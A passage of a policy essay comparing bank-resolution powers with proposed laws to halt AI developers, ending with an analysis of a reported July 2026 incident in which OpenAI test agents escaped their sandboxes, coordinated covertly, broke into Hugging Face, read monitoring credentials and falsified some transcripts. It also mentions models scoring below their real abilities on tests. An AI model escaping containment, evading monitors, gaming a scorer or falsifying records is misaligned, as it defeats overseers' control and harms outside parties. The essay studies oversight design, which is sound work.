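A companion proposal would reward banks for this kind of readiness. According to Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (June 2026)*, a large bank could cut its annual insurance rate by half a basis point (0.005 percent) by passing a test of its virtual data room, and by another half a basis point by giving the FDIC temporary access to its internal systems and certain outside suppliers. With both reductions, a bank that pays premiums on $500 billion would save up to $50 million a year.

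The obvious objection is that the FDIC would have less information about the banks. Sixteen would stop filing, and the rest could satisfy the rule with submissions that were complete but not very useful. KPMG also says the proposal would limit the FDIC's direct engagement with bank staff, even though Hill himself thinks such contact is often more useful than the plan. The law firm Freshfields, in *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026), points out that the FDIC had expanded this regime after the 2023 failures. The FDIC would now be shrinking the regime before another large failure had shown whether the expansion helped.

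Comments were due by 31 August (Orrick, *FDIC proposes assessment and resolution submission changes for insured depository institutions*, 2026), and the FDIC does not appear to have adopted a final rule since. KPMG reports that the FDIC has already waived current filings while the proposal is pending, and that new ones would come due at least 270 days after a final rule takes effect. If the rule took effect on 1 January 2027, the first new filings would be due no earlier than 28 September that year.

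On 30 October the board proposed ending another requirement, Part 370, which since 2016 has made banks with two million or more accounts build systems that calculate how much of each customer's money is insured. Gayed (2026) describes this as work the FDIC is supposed to do itself, in the investment newsletter *The FDIC Is Taking Back a Job It Handed 31 Big Banks*. That view is reasonable if the agency can do the calculations for millions of accounts over a weekend.

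Regulators have been more cautious with the holding-company plans. In May they found no new shortcomings in the plans of the eight largest American banking groups and gave less detailed instructions for the next full plans, due in 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch, But Not A Lower Bar*. Hill expects to discuss further changes with the Federal Reserve.

### Are officials too scared to use it?

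In *Too Scared to Use*, an Iowa Law Review article, Jeffery Zhang (2026) asks why officials used neither living wills nor orderly liquidation in March 2023, after banks and regulators had spent many hours preparing both. He gives two explanations.

First, Title II deals with one firm at a time. It may work when a single company has made bad decisions, but in a general panic people also doubt the firms that officials have not seized. Calming the panic takes a system-wide measure, such as the Federal Reserve's lending program of March 2023.

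His second explanation is that officials will not try an untested tool during a panic. They know little about what is happening, lobbyists are pressing for a bailout, and a mistake could put millions out of work. A method that worked last time looks safer. Each time officials avoid the new tool, investors have less reason to believe they will ever use it.

Defenders of Title II can reply that it is a last resort and that the bank failures of March 2023 did not require it. Title II does not cover insured banks such as Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, and Signature had no holding company to seize. Silicon Valley Bank's parent filed for ordinary bankruptcy within days, and officials could hardly have found that the filing threatened financial stability.

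This reply defeats the American half of Zhang's evidence, because officials in Washington would have left a power that did not fit the case unused whether or not they were scared. Sixteen years without a seizure is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because suitable failures are rare. If the chance of one were 4 percent a year, there would be a 52 percent chance of none in sixteen years, and therefore no seizure, however willing officials were to act.

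Credit Suisse is better evidence for him. It was the kind of bank the international rules were written for, and the Swiss had a plan ready but did not use it. Gould quotes the Swiss finance minister of the time as saying that following the plan was legally possible but that "the economic damage would be considerable". Doubts about American securities law may have contributed, so fear of a first attempt was probably not the only reason. But an American Treasury Secretary with a similar bank would be similarly tempted to avoid a first attempt.

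The need to borrow might add to the reluctance. *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that the FDIC has strong reasons to avoid borrowing from the Treasury for a seizure. Officials would have to defend the loan to a public that had heard there would be no more bailouts.

Zhang is right about system-wide panics, but this does not count against having Title II. In March 2023 officials combined receivership for two banks with lending to all the others, and they could combine a Title II seizure with the same kind of lending.

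He proposes extending the regime to "almost-too-big-to-fail" firms, whose collapse would be disruptive but would not immediately threaten the whole system. Officials could then gain experience on cases where a mistake would do less harm. However, Title II requires a finding that bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability. Congress would have to relax that test, and more companies could then be seized after a one-day hearing. People who already think officials have too much discretion would have good reason to object.

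### Keeping an unused halt power usable

A power to halt AI developers could stay in the law for similar reasons. It would cost little while nobody used it, and its opponents would need 60 votes in the Senate to repeal it. But the knowledge needed to use it would go out of date faster than in banking. Much of a bank's legal structure may be the same three years after it files a plan. A developer that replaced its leading model every six months would release six models in that time. Officials using the old filing might not know which data centres ran the newest model, and a test written for the first model could miss what the sixth could do. Government engineers who understood these systems could earn more at a developer, and they would have little reason to stay in a quiet year.

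Drills would help most. Commerce could give a developer 24 hours to identify every place a named model was running, then watch the developer shut it down on a sample of servers. The FDIC and other American agencies have already joined the Bank of England in similar exercises on the failure of a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers in large markets.

Drills cost money, and one that interrupted a live service could harm customers. A drill on a few spare servers is safer but proves less. Developers may also learn to pass a predictable exercise without being ready for a real order. Congress could encourage them to take drills seriously by adapting the FDIC's proposed discount. Because developers pay no insurance premiums, the reward would have to be something else, such as fewer routine audits. A voluntary program would mostly attract companies that were already well prepared,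 so the largest developers should have to take part, with rewards for good results.

Congress could also require Commerce to report each year on its readiness, including how many trained staff it had, when it last tested each developer and how long the shutdown took. Gould's criticism applies here, since even a short report can grow to require a great deal of work. Publishing the results could also show attackers which company was slowest to respond. And a weakness can remain after it is reported, as the FDIC's unfinished work on its inspector general's recommendations shows. Limiting the report to a few figures and sending the sensitive ones to Congress in private would avoid the first two problems, but reported weaknesses could still go unfixed.

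Sunset dates are the riskiest of the three. A rule like the one in Ricketts' bill, which cancels powers that nobody has used, makes some sense for optional regulations but very little for emergency powers. A halt power might go unused because no model had been dangerous enough, and officials who feared losing it would have a reason to issue an unnecessary order. A fixed expiry date, such as five years after enactment, would at least make Congress review the law. But Congress could let the law lapse during an unrelated dispute, and skilled staff might leave as the date approached.

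It would be safer to put the expiry date on the technical rules and keep the power permanent. Commerce's test methods could lapse after a year unless it renewed or replaced them. If they lapsed, the Secretary could still issue a provisional order, but would have to explain to Congress why the department had no current tests. Yearly revision would burden a small staff, and developers would reasonably complain that the standard kept changing. But a standard left unchanged for five years would soon test for the wrong things.

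## Whether standby powers change firms before a crisis

Officials have never used Title II, but an unused power can still change how companies behave. If lenders expect to lose money when a bank fails, they will charge a risky bank more than a safe one, which gives the risky bank a reason to become safer. A power to halt AI developers might likewise affect them long before anyone used it.

### How an expected rescue lowers borrowing costs

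Suppose a bank borrows $100 billion from bondholders. If the bank fails, they lose 40 cents on the dollar unless the government rescues it, in which case they lose nothing. To cover their expected loss, they must charge 40 percent of the loan times the chance of failure times the chance that no rescue follows. The table compares banks with a 2 percent and a 4 percent chance of failing each year.

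| Believed chance of rescue | Yearly charge, safer bank ($ million) | Yearly charge, riskier bank ($ million) | Riskier bank's saving if it halves its risk ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 80% | 160 | 320 | 160 |
| 0% | 800 | 1,600 | 800 |

When bondholders are 95 percent sure of a rescue, the riskier bank saves only $40 million a year by halving its risk, and its risky business may well earn more than that. When they are 80 percent sure, the bank saves $160 million. A standby power can therefore have some effect without convincing everyone that officials would use it.

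The effect of standby powers is hard to measure because governments also raised capital requirements after 2008. More capital makes a bank less likely to fail, so its debt can become cheaper and its business safer whatever lenders believe about rescues.

### Did American banks take less risk?

Ignatowski and Korte's *Wishful Thinking or Effective Threat?* (2014) uses the fact that Title II changed the law more for some banking groups than for others. The FDIC could already seize insured banks, but this power covered only about 11 percent of Goldman Sachs's subsidiaries. The study compared banks in groups that held more than 30 percent of their assets outside that older power to banks for which that share was below 10 percent. It covered the two years before the government proposed Title II and the two years after it became law.

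The main measure of safety is the z-score, which adds a bank's return on assets to its ratio of capital to assets, then divides the sum by the standard deviation of the return. A bank with a 1 percent return, 9 percent capital and a standard deviation of 2 percent has a z-score of 5, so its return would have to fall by five standard deviations to wipe out its capital. The z-scores of the more affected banks rose by more than 7 percent on average, while those of the other banks hardly changed. The more affected banks also held fewer risky securities and approved fewer mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income.

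Capital is part of the z-score, so pressure to raise capital could have produced the same result if it fell mainly on the affected banks. To check this, Ignatowski and Korte left out banks whose groups had gone through the Federal Reserve's 2009 stress tests, which required some of them to raise capital. They also roughly adjusted for the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit. The result held both times. When they repeated the analysis as if the law had been introduced in 2007, they found no difference between the two sets of banks.

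The largest banks did not become safer. Those most affected by Title II may even have taken more risk, both among banks in the eight most important American groups and among banks with more than $50 billion in assets. Ignatowski and Korte suggest that these banks did not believe officials would seize them.

This pattern is a problem for the view that Title II made banks more careful. Officials can use Title II only if a company's failure would seriously harm financial stability, so the smaller groups, which did become safer, had the least reason to fear it. They may still have feared it because they didn't know which failures officials would consider harmful enough. Or they may have become safer because they were recovering from a crisis that had hurt them more than ordinary banks. Ignatowski and Korte found a similar effect when they compared banks that had started out equally risky, which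 makes the recovery explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

### What lenders now expect

*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) estimates how likely lenders to the largest American banks think a government rescue is. Shareholders can lose heavily even when the government protects lenders, so share prices indicate how likely a bank is to become insolvent. The price of its debt also depends on whether lenders expect a rescue. If a bank pays more to borrow than its risk of insolvency explains, lenders probably think a rescue has become less likely.

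*Still too big to fail?* (American Economic Association, 2025) reports on a study of six banks from 2001 to 2023. Before the crisis, market prices implied only a 5 percent chance that the government would let lenders to an insolvent bank take losses. This rose to about 10 percent after the crisis and later to 20 percent. Adjusted for insolvency risk, the banks' cost of borrowing from investors was about 170 percent higher than before. Even so, the study's model puts the chance of a rescue at about 87 percent on average.

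These figures fit the simple example above. If the believed chance of rescue falls from 95 to 87 percent, the charge becomes 2.6 times as large, which is close to the 2.7 times produced by a 170 percent increase.

Adjusting for insolvency risk removes much of the effect of higher capital, but it does not isolate the effect of Title II, because Lehman's bankruptcy had already shown that lenders to a large firm could lose money. Higher borrowing costs also don't prove that the banks became more careful. EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?*, a note on an early draft of the study, argues that large banks no longer use cheap funding to grow rapidly. Higher capital requirements could also have slowed their growth.

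Acharya and Anginer examined how much more lenders charge a firm when it becomes riskier. Before Dodd-Frank took effect, this increase was smaller for large financial firms than for small ones, as one would expect if lenders were counting on a rescue. After 2012, Acharya and Anginer found no such difference. This matters because lenders influence a bank's choices only if they charge more for additional risk.

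#### Evidence from several countries

FSB (2021) reviewed the reforms for large banks in its member countries and concluded that they had made these banks safer and easier to wind down. The evidence was indirect because few banks had gone through the new procedures. The FSB's 2020 draft of the review, *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms*, found that large banks' advantage in borrowing costs had shrunk since 2012 but was still at least as big as before the crisis.

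Berndt and colleagues find that lenders are less confident of a rescue, but the advantage a bank gets from an expected rescue can still grow, because it also depends on how likely the bank is to need one. Suppose lenders in 2005 thought the bank in the example had a 0.5 percent chance of failing and a 95 percent chance of rescue if it did. The expected rescue would have saved the bank $190 million a year. If lenders later put those chances at 2 percent and 87 percent, it would save the bank about $700 million a year.

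The most convincing test in the FSB draft compares parent companies with their own subsidiaries. Since 2014, insuring the parents' debt against default has become more expensive relative to insuring the subsidiaries' debt. Each parent and its subsidiaries belong to the same group, so a change in the group's overall capital should not explain the difference. Lenders apparently believe that the parent's bondholders would take losses first, as the FDIC's single-point-of-entry strategy intends. But an ordinary bankruptcy of the parent could also have that result, so Title II may not be the only reason for this belief.

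#### Kupiec's objection

Paul Kupiec, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Congress that Dodd-Frank had failed to end large banks' funding advantage. In *What Makes a Bank Systemically Important?* (2014), he divided each bank's interest expense by its liabilities and compared banks above and below $100 billion in assets. In 2005–2007 the large banks paid slightly more on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. They paid about 0.33 percentage points a year less in 2012, and about 0.23 less in 2013 and early 2014.

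Kupiec acknowledged that this did not prove expected rescues were the cause. His comparison does not adjust for risk or the kinds of debt each bank had. Interest rates had also fallen close to zero by 2012, which could have lowered costs faster for large banks if they relied more on short-term borrowing.

His figures also cover only insured banks and exclude their parent companies. A single-point-of-entry seizure is meant to protect the bank's creditors, so Title II could make the parent's debt more expensive and the bank's debt cheaper. That would fit both his figures and the FSB's. Kupiec made the related argument that the strategy extends government guarantees to subsidiaries and may protect more of their creditors than the older system would have.

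#### When lenders believe the threat

Lenders who expect losses have more reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. Beck, Radev and Schnabel, in *Bank Resolution Regimes and Systemic Risk*, studied 22 countries and found that bad shocks such as Lehman's default raised systemic risk more, and good news reduced it more, where officials had fuller powers over failing banks. A power that makes banks more careful in normal years could therefore make a general panic worse.

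### Living wills as a direct channel

Living wills can change banks even if lenders ignore Title II. If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly reject a large group's plan and the group does not fix it, the agencies can impose changes and eventually break up the group. In 2016, the agencies rejected five of the eight largest groups' plans. The groups generally followed new guidance in their 2017 plans, which passed.

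According to *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), the planning requirements caused groups to reshape their legal structures and required them to estimate how much capital and cash they would need while failing. The groups built these estimates into their internal rules, so the estimates can limit what a group does today and could help determine when it files for bankruptcy.

Gould opposes much of this influence, so he has little reason to exaggerate its benefits. He checked some of the estimates as a consultant and thinks they depend too heavily on assumptions. The groups remained complex after the changes. The FSB's 2020 draft found that the average globally important bank still had more than a thousand subsidiaries in over 40 jurisdictions. Any pressure from the plans will weaken if regulators complete their 2026 cuts to planning.

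#### GE Capital and MetLife

Dodd-Frank also lets a council of regulators, chaired by the Treasury Secretary, designate a nonbank financial company as systemically important. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company under stricter standards. The council designated GE Capital, General Electric's lending arm, in 2013. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business. The council removed the designation in June 2016, after GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half and reduced its reliance on short-term borrowing.

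GE Capital had become less dangerous, as Congress would have wanted, but the threat of a Title II seizure was probably not the main reason. Designation brought immediate costs, and General Electric also wanted to focus on manufacturing.

The insurer MetLife challenged its designation in court. The Financial Stability Oversight Council had designated it systemically important in December 2014, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, overturned the decision. She ruled that the council had not properly assessed how likely MetLife was to fall into financial distress, as its own guidance required, and had ignored the costs of designation. The government dropped its appeal in 2018, so MetLife escaped the designation without having to show that it had become safer.

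Vague standards can encourage a lawsuit of this kind, because a company that doesn't know what makes it dangerous cannot easily fix the problem. Kupiec complained in 2014 that the council did not have to say which features led it to designate a company. The council had also designated companies before anyone knew which stricter rules would apply to them. By January 2026 the Federal Reserve was supervising no designated companies, according to Gould.

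### How AI developers might respond

Congress has not passed a halt law, so predictions about how developers would respond to one are conjecture. Evidence from finance makes some of these predictions more plausible.

| Possible response to a halt law | Closest evidence from finance |
|---|---|
| Investors charge more for dangerous projects | Prices suggest lenders to the largest banks expect bigger losses than before 2008 |
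| Developers build shutdown controls and separable systems | Banks reorganized after regulators rejected their living wills |
| Developers move outside the law's reach | GE Capital shrank until it lost its designation |
| Developers become too embedded to stop | The largest banks did not become safer after Title II |
| Developers hide incidents | These studies did not examine it |

#### Better controls

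Suppose a model earns its developer $50 million a day, so a 45-day halt would cost $2.25 billion. If the developer could switch off only the dangerous feature and keep four-fifths of the income, it would lose $450 million, a saving of $1.8 billion. With a 5 percent chance of an order each year, the ability to switch off that feature alone is worth $90 million a year. That ability is worth nothing if the developer thinks officials would never act, or if the law allows only complete shutdowns. The partial orders in the FRONTIER Act would therefore encourage developers to build systems whose features can be switched off separately.

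Investors would strengthen this incentive if they asked about shutdown controls before lending. Lenders and cloud-computing suppliers would probably care most, because they receive fixed payments and gain little from a risky model's success. Shareholders might accept the chance of a halt in return for a large profit.

Investors will demand a higher return from a more dangerous developer only if they think danger leads to an order. After the June 2026 export-control order, which rested on no published standard, an investor might reasonably worry more about a developer's relations with the White House than about danger. The developer would then have a better reason to spend money on lobbying than on safety.

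#### A false baseline of safety

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns that a mandatory kill switch could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with developers meeting the government's minimum instead of competing to be safer. Lieu, the bill's Democratic sponsor, argued when he introduced it that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions, so they need kill switches to prevent catastrophic harm, and the government needs clear authority to shut down rogue models.

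Lieu's argument suggests an answer to Thierer's concern about incentives, though it does not address that concern directly. A minimum standard would improve any developer that cannot reliably stop its model. Customers can't easily see which developers those are, so competition may do little to improve this kind of safety.

Thierer's warning applies more strongly to developers that would otherwise have done more. Living wills are a partial parallel. Banks wrote them to satisfy regulators' guidance, and Gould thinks the result was mostly a compliance exercise. A halt law could reduce the problem by requiring a test of whether a shutdown works instead of prescribing how to build one.

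#### Hiding incidents

A rough calculation illustrates Maldonado's concern that the threat of a halt discourages developers from reporting flaws. Suppose reporting a serious flaw brings a 50 percent chance of the $2.25 billion halt, for an expected cost of $1.125 billion. If the developer hides the flaw, officials have a 10 percent chance of discovering it and will order the halt if they do, so the expected cost is $225 million. The fine for concealment would have to be $9 billion to make hiding the flaw as costly as reporting it.

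Leniency toward developers that report flaws could work better. If a developer that reported a flaw had time to fix it, and the chance of a halt fell to 5 percent, reporting would cost it $112.5 million on average, less than hiding the flaw would cost even with no fine. Officials would still need to act immediately on urgent dangers, so some developers would have a reason to conceal the worst flaws. Inspections that raised the chance of discovery would matter most for those flaws.

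#### Moving abroad or staying below the line

Thierer also argues that American rules could put American developers at a disadvantage because the rules do not bind Chinese developers. A developer could respond by training its models in another country. An order under the FRONTIER Act would still bind the company and its affiliates, but it could be harder to enforce.

Research on banks is mixed. Altieri and Radev, in *Bank Resolution, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Systemic Risk*, found that parent banks whose foreign subsidiaries faced more lenient rules contributed less to systemic risk in developed countries but more in developing ones. The study concerns the risk that banks pose, so it is only indirect evidence about where an AI developer would choose to train.

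A developer could also stay in the United States and keep its training runs just below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. GE Capital became less dangerous by shrinking, but a model trained with slightly less computing power could be just as dangerous as one above the threshold. Congress could let officials extend the bill to smaller models that score above a set level on tests of dangerous abilities, though developers would then have a reason to make their models score below their real abilities.

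#### Becoming too embedded to stop

A developer whose model helps run hospitals and power companies may expect officials to hesitate before halting it. A developer can end up in this position without planning to, since any successful product gains customers who depend on it. The expectation would still weaken the law's effect on the developers whose failures could do the most damage. The largest banks may likewise have doubted that anyone would seize them.

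Officials' threat to halt a developer would be more believable if a halt did less harm to others. A harsher order would not help, because it would hurt the developer's customers more. Congress could require hospitals and other essential users to keep a tested substitute from another supplier, or require the developer to keep an older model ready. Either would cost money every year, but the developer could no longer count on its customers' dependence to protect it from a halt.

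## July 2026: the Hugging Face attack as a test of a halt order

No halt law exists, so nobody can observe how developers behave under one, but an incident in July 2026 shows what officials would have had to work with. AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a program in which a model carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. Hugging Face shut the agents out, and OpenAI stopped them a week later without any government order.

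### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept the agents apart from one another and off the internet. To measure the models' full ability, it left out some of the safeguards in its commercial products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack came mainly from a research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part.

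The agents got around the controls, left messages for one another on an internal software service, and searched outside systems for anything that would help them pass the test. Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

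Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The date Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's timeline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board. They decide not to stop the test |
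| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks out the software service. OpenAI makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | An alert about its own systems leads OpenAI to the link with Hugging Face, and it stops the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and related versions |
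| August | OpenAI pauses part of its training |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |

### A Title II process, day by day

Suppose Congress had already copied Title II for AI, including its three approvals, written findings and 24-hour court hearing.

Before 16 July, officials would have had nothing to act on. Only OpenAI staff knew about the message board, and the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not grasp its significance. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company had informed law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the attack. Officials could have opened an investigation that day but could not have named a developer in an order.

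No one could have made the findings before Monday 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. In March 2023, just under three days passed between the agencies' first informal talks about Silicon Valley Bank and the Treasury Secretary's signature. At that speed, a Secretary would have signed a halt order on Thursday 23 July, and a contested hearing could have delayed the halt until Friday. By Thursday, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family had stopped.

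The order would still have been useful, because that report was incomplete. OpenAI stopped training and running the model and its derivatives on 25 July but missed one version, which it shut down on 29 July. Outside inspectors appointed under an order might have found that version sooner.

On 23 July a judge could have seen Hugging Face's log of more than 17,000 events, the matching credentials and OpenAI's security alerts. These would easily have shown that the agents had attacked an outside company, but they would have been much weaker evidence of what the agents might do next. The two companies' first public accounts also described materially different routes into Hugging Face, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out. Most of the remaining evidence belonged to OpenAI, which would have been fighting the order.

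Better evidence took weeks to assemble. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done. This was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. Bank supervisors only have to guard against falsification by people, such as a bank's managers. A judge ruling in July would have had no way of knowing which records to trust.

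The Secretary would also have had to decide which models to stop. An order against the research model alone would not have covered GPT-5.6 Sol or an unreleased model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major model. On 19 July the unreleased Astra-family model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to the internal software service.

Halting Sol everywhere would have cut off paying customers, and OpenAI had a good argument against doing so. After the attack, it tested models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls and found that these could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is the company's own result and was not available on 23 July, but it suggests that officials should have banned tests without those controls and left the commercial service running.

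### Would the AI Kill Switch Act have applied?

In August, Lieu cited "unauthorized hacks of other companies" as a reason to pass his bill this year, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). But the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a drafting stamp of 13 July, a week before anyone connected the attack to OpenAI. The bill also fits the incident badly.

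An incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment. DHS could argue that the environment stopped being controlled once the agents reached the internet, and that Hugging Face had never agreed to take part. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still trying to pass their assigned test, and that the bill does not require "other structured testing" to be controlled. OpenAI's reading fits the wording better, but DHS's makes more sense because the exemption presumably exists so that companies can provoke bad behaviour where it does no harm.

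DHS might have had a stronger case in May, although much less had gone wrong by then. Agents first left messages for one another and reached the internet during training runs, which are arguably not tests. DHS could have called this a "loss-of-control scenario", the bill's term for a system pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend.

The research model might also fall outside the bill because OpenAI had never offered it to anyone. The bill's sales and revenue tests both refer to "such technology". If that phrase means a single model, even a commercial one would be exempt in the year of its launch, because it would have earned nothing the year before.

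DHS could fix that, since the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule. It probably could not fix the testing exemption, because that clause mentions only companies and systems, although Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the department's cybersecurity agency would also determine which incidents count.

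If the bill had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days from 20 July to report the attack. That deadline, 4 August, fell six days after OpenAI shut down the last version of the model. DHS could then have ordered OpenAI to keep the model off, preserve the weights and records, and confirm that it had complied. The bill's list of things DHS can stop does not include training, but an order "may include" the listed actions, so DHS might argue that they are only examples. OpenAI could have asked the D.C. Circuit to review the order, but it would have had to obey in the meantime unless the court suspended the order.

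### Would the FRONTIER Act have applied?

The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and has no general exemption for testing. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it probably used enough computing power to qualify. The attack also matches two kinds of conduct in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control.

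The main difficulty would have been the amount of harm. The agents took credentials and some internal data, which falls far short of $1 billion in damage or 50 serious injuries, so the Secretary would have had to predict much worse harm. That prediction would have been plausible, because many companies download models and data from Hugging Face, and agents able to tamper with those files might have caused widespread damage. But Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. The bill's single-incident rule could also have been an obstacle if the harm was spread across many companies.

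The answer also depends on the date of the order. On 12 July the danger was present, but no official knew about it. On 20 July OpenAI stopped the test and blocked its research workloads from sending traffic out, so a Secretary acting on the 21st would have had to explain why a risk from a stopped model was still "impending". The bill has no rule on whether a developer's own pause removes the risk, even though the developer can end that pause at any time. Congress could settle this by treating a pause as removing the risk only if the developer promises not to restart without giving notice.

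The bill's reporting rule might have helped more than its emergency orders. A developer would have to report a "critical safety incident", which includes losing control of a model, within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. OpenAI's report would have been due on 23 July if the 72 hours ran from 20 July, or on 30 June if they ran from 27 June, when staff traced suspicious network activity to the agents. The earlier deadline fell eleven days before the agents entered Hugging Face.

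It is unclear which date applies, because the U.S. House of Representatives bill does not define loss of control or specify whether a company knows something when its on-call staff do and its leaders do not. If Commerce had received a report by 30 June, it could have ordered an extra assessment by OpenAI's independent verifier. That order requires no finding of imminent catastrophe, so it would have been a realistic step when nobody outside the company had reported any damage.

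### What made it different from a bank failure

A failing bank usually gives outsiders some warning. Its share price falls, depositors leave, and its account at the Federal Reserve may be overdrawn. In June 2026 the only comparable warnings were inside OpenAI, and the staff who investigated one of them let the test continue.

The test was also a poor measure of danger. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The test was meant to measure a dangerous ability, but it therefore helped produce dangerous behaviour, partly because the agents kept going when they should have given up.

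Informed people still disagree about why the agents attacked. OpenAI says a main reason was that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI also blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" in its technical report, but calls the attack a "warning shot" in its public summary. Both descriptions can be true, but a developer fighting a halt order would stress how unusual the circumstances were, and the Secretary would quote the warning.

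Bankers also disagreed about what Lehman's assets were worth, but they agreed on what they were trying to measure. Officials assessing an AI model would have to forecast how it would behave in conditions that nobody had tested.

#### Speed

Closing a bank on a Friday gives officials the weekend to work, but the attack on Hugging Face ran from Saturday to Monday. According to Dubach's summary, agents took control of an outside system on 9 July, 93 minutes after their first recorded action. They carried out 17,613 actions, averaging more than two a minute until Hugging Face cut them off.

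No government approval process can finish in 93 minutes, so the initial stop has to come from the developer or the victim. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that when its monitoring system raises one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff therefore need a reason to continue, whereas Title II requires officials to prove their case before they act. The lower standard is sensible here because a false alarm interrupts one experiment, while a wrongful seizure can destroy a company. A halt law could make such a rule compulsory and reserve government orders for later decisions, such as when the model may run again.

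#### Copies

If the agents had copied the research model's weights to an outside server, an order against OpenAI would not have stopped that copy. The FDIC does not face this problem when it seizes a bank, because no copy of the bank can keep lending elsewhere. Agents can also leave behind things that other models can use, as the 19 July break-in showed. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 repositories that they had used for messages. An order that only required OpenAI to switch off the model would have left these accounts and repositories in place.

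#### Staff and expertise

The FDIC has been closing banks since the 1930s, but the AI office the FRONTIER Act would create does not exist. The independent investigation in August depended on three researchers invited by OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for running AI models. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers say they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

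METR now wants investigators to have much deeper access, enough to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers access to records, staff and systems, which covers most of this. It does not specify whether they could rerun a dangerous model to see if it misbehaved again.

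An AI agency would also need a capable model of its own, because officials investigating a developer should not have to rely on that developer's model to read the evidence. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the material because it contained real attack commands, so the company used an open-weight model on its own computers.

### What complying with an order would involve

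The hardest part of OpenAI's own shutdown seems to have been finding every copy. Nine days passed between stopping the test and shutting down the last known version, although the company controlled the computers and had every reason to hurry. If a halt order gave a developer only 24 hours to list every running copy, the developer would probably miss some.

Cutting network access is quicker because nobody has to find each copy first. OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing traffic from the affected research workloads, then allowed some work to resume under tighter controls. A full block also stops harmless research. It is probably the right first step for internal experiments, but it would be a bad one for a hospital's AI service.

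Stopping the agents does not secure the weights. OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. Deleting every copy would have removed one risk but destroyed evidence that investigators needed. The Kill Switch Act deals with this by requiring a company to preserve the weights after an order.

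Outsiders then have to check that the model is off. Under the Kill Switch Act, DHS could use audits, on-site inspection or telemetry, the records that computers produce automatically. Telemetry would be unreliable if the agents could alter it, and Axios reports that the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Inspectors would need some evidence from systems the agents could not reach, such as a cloud company's usage records or a data centre's electricity meter. A meter can show that machines are busy but not which model they are running, so inspectors would also have to examine a sample of them.

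### Could OpenAI have managed without an order?

Lawmakers cite the attack as evidence that safety cannot rest on developers' voluntary commitments, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. OpenAI's response after 19 July is the best evidence against this view. The company stopped the test within about a day of the alert, and a Secretary could hardly have acted sooner. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public the next day.

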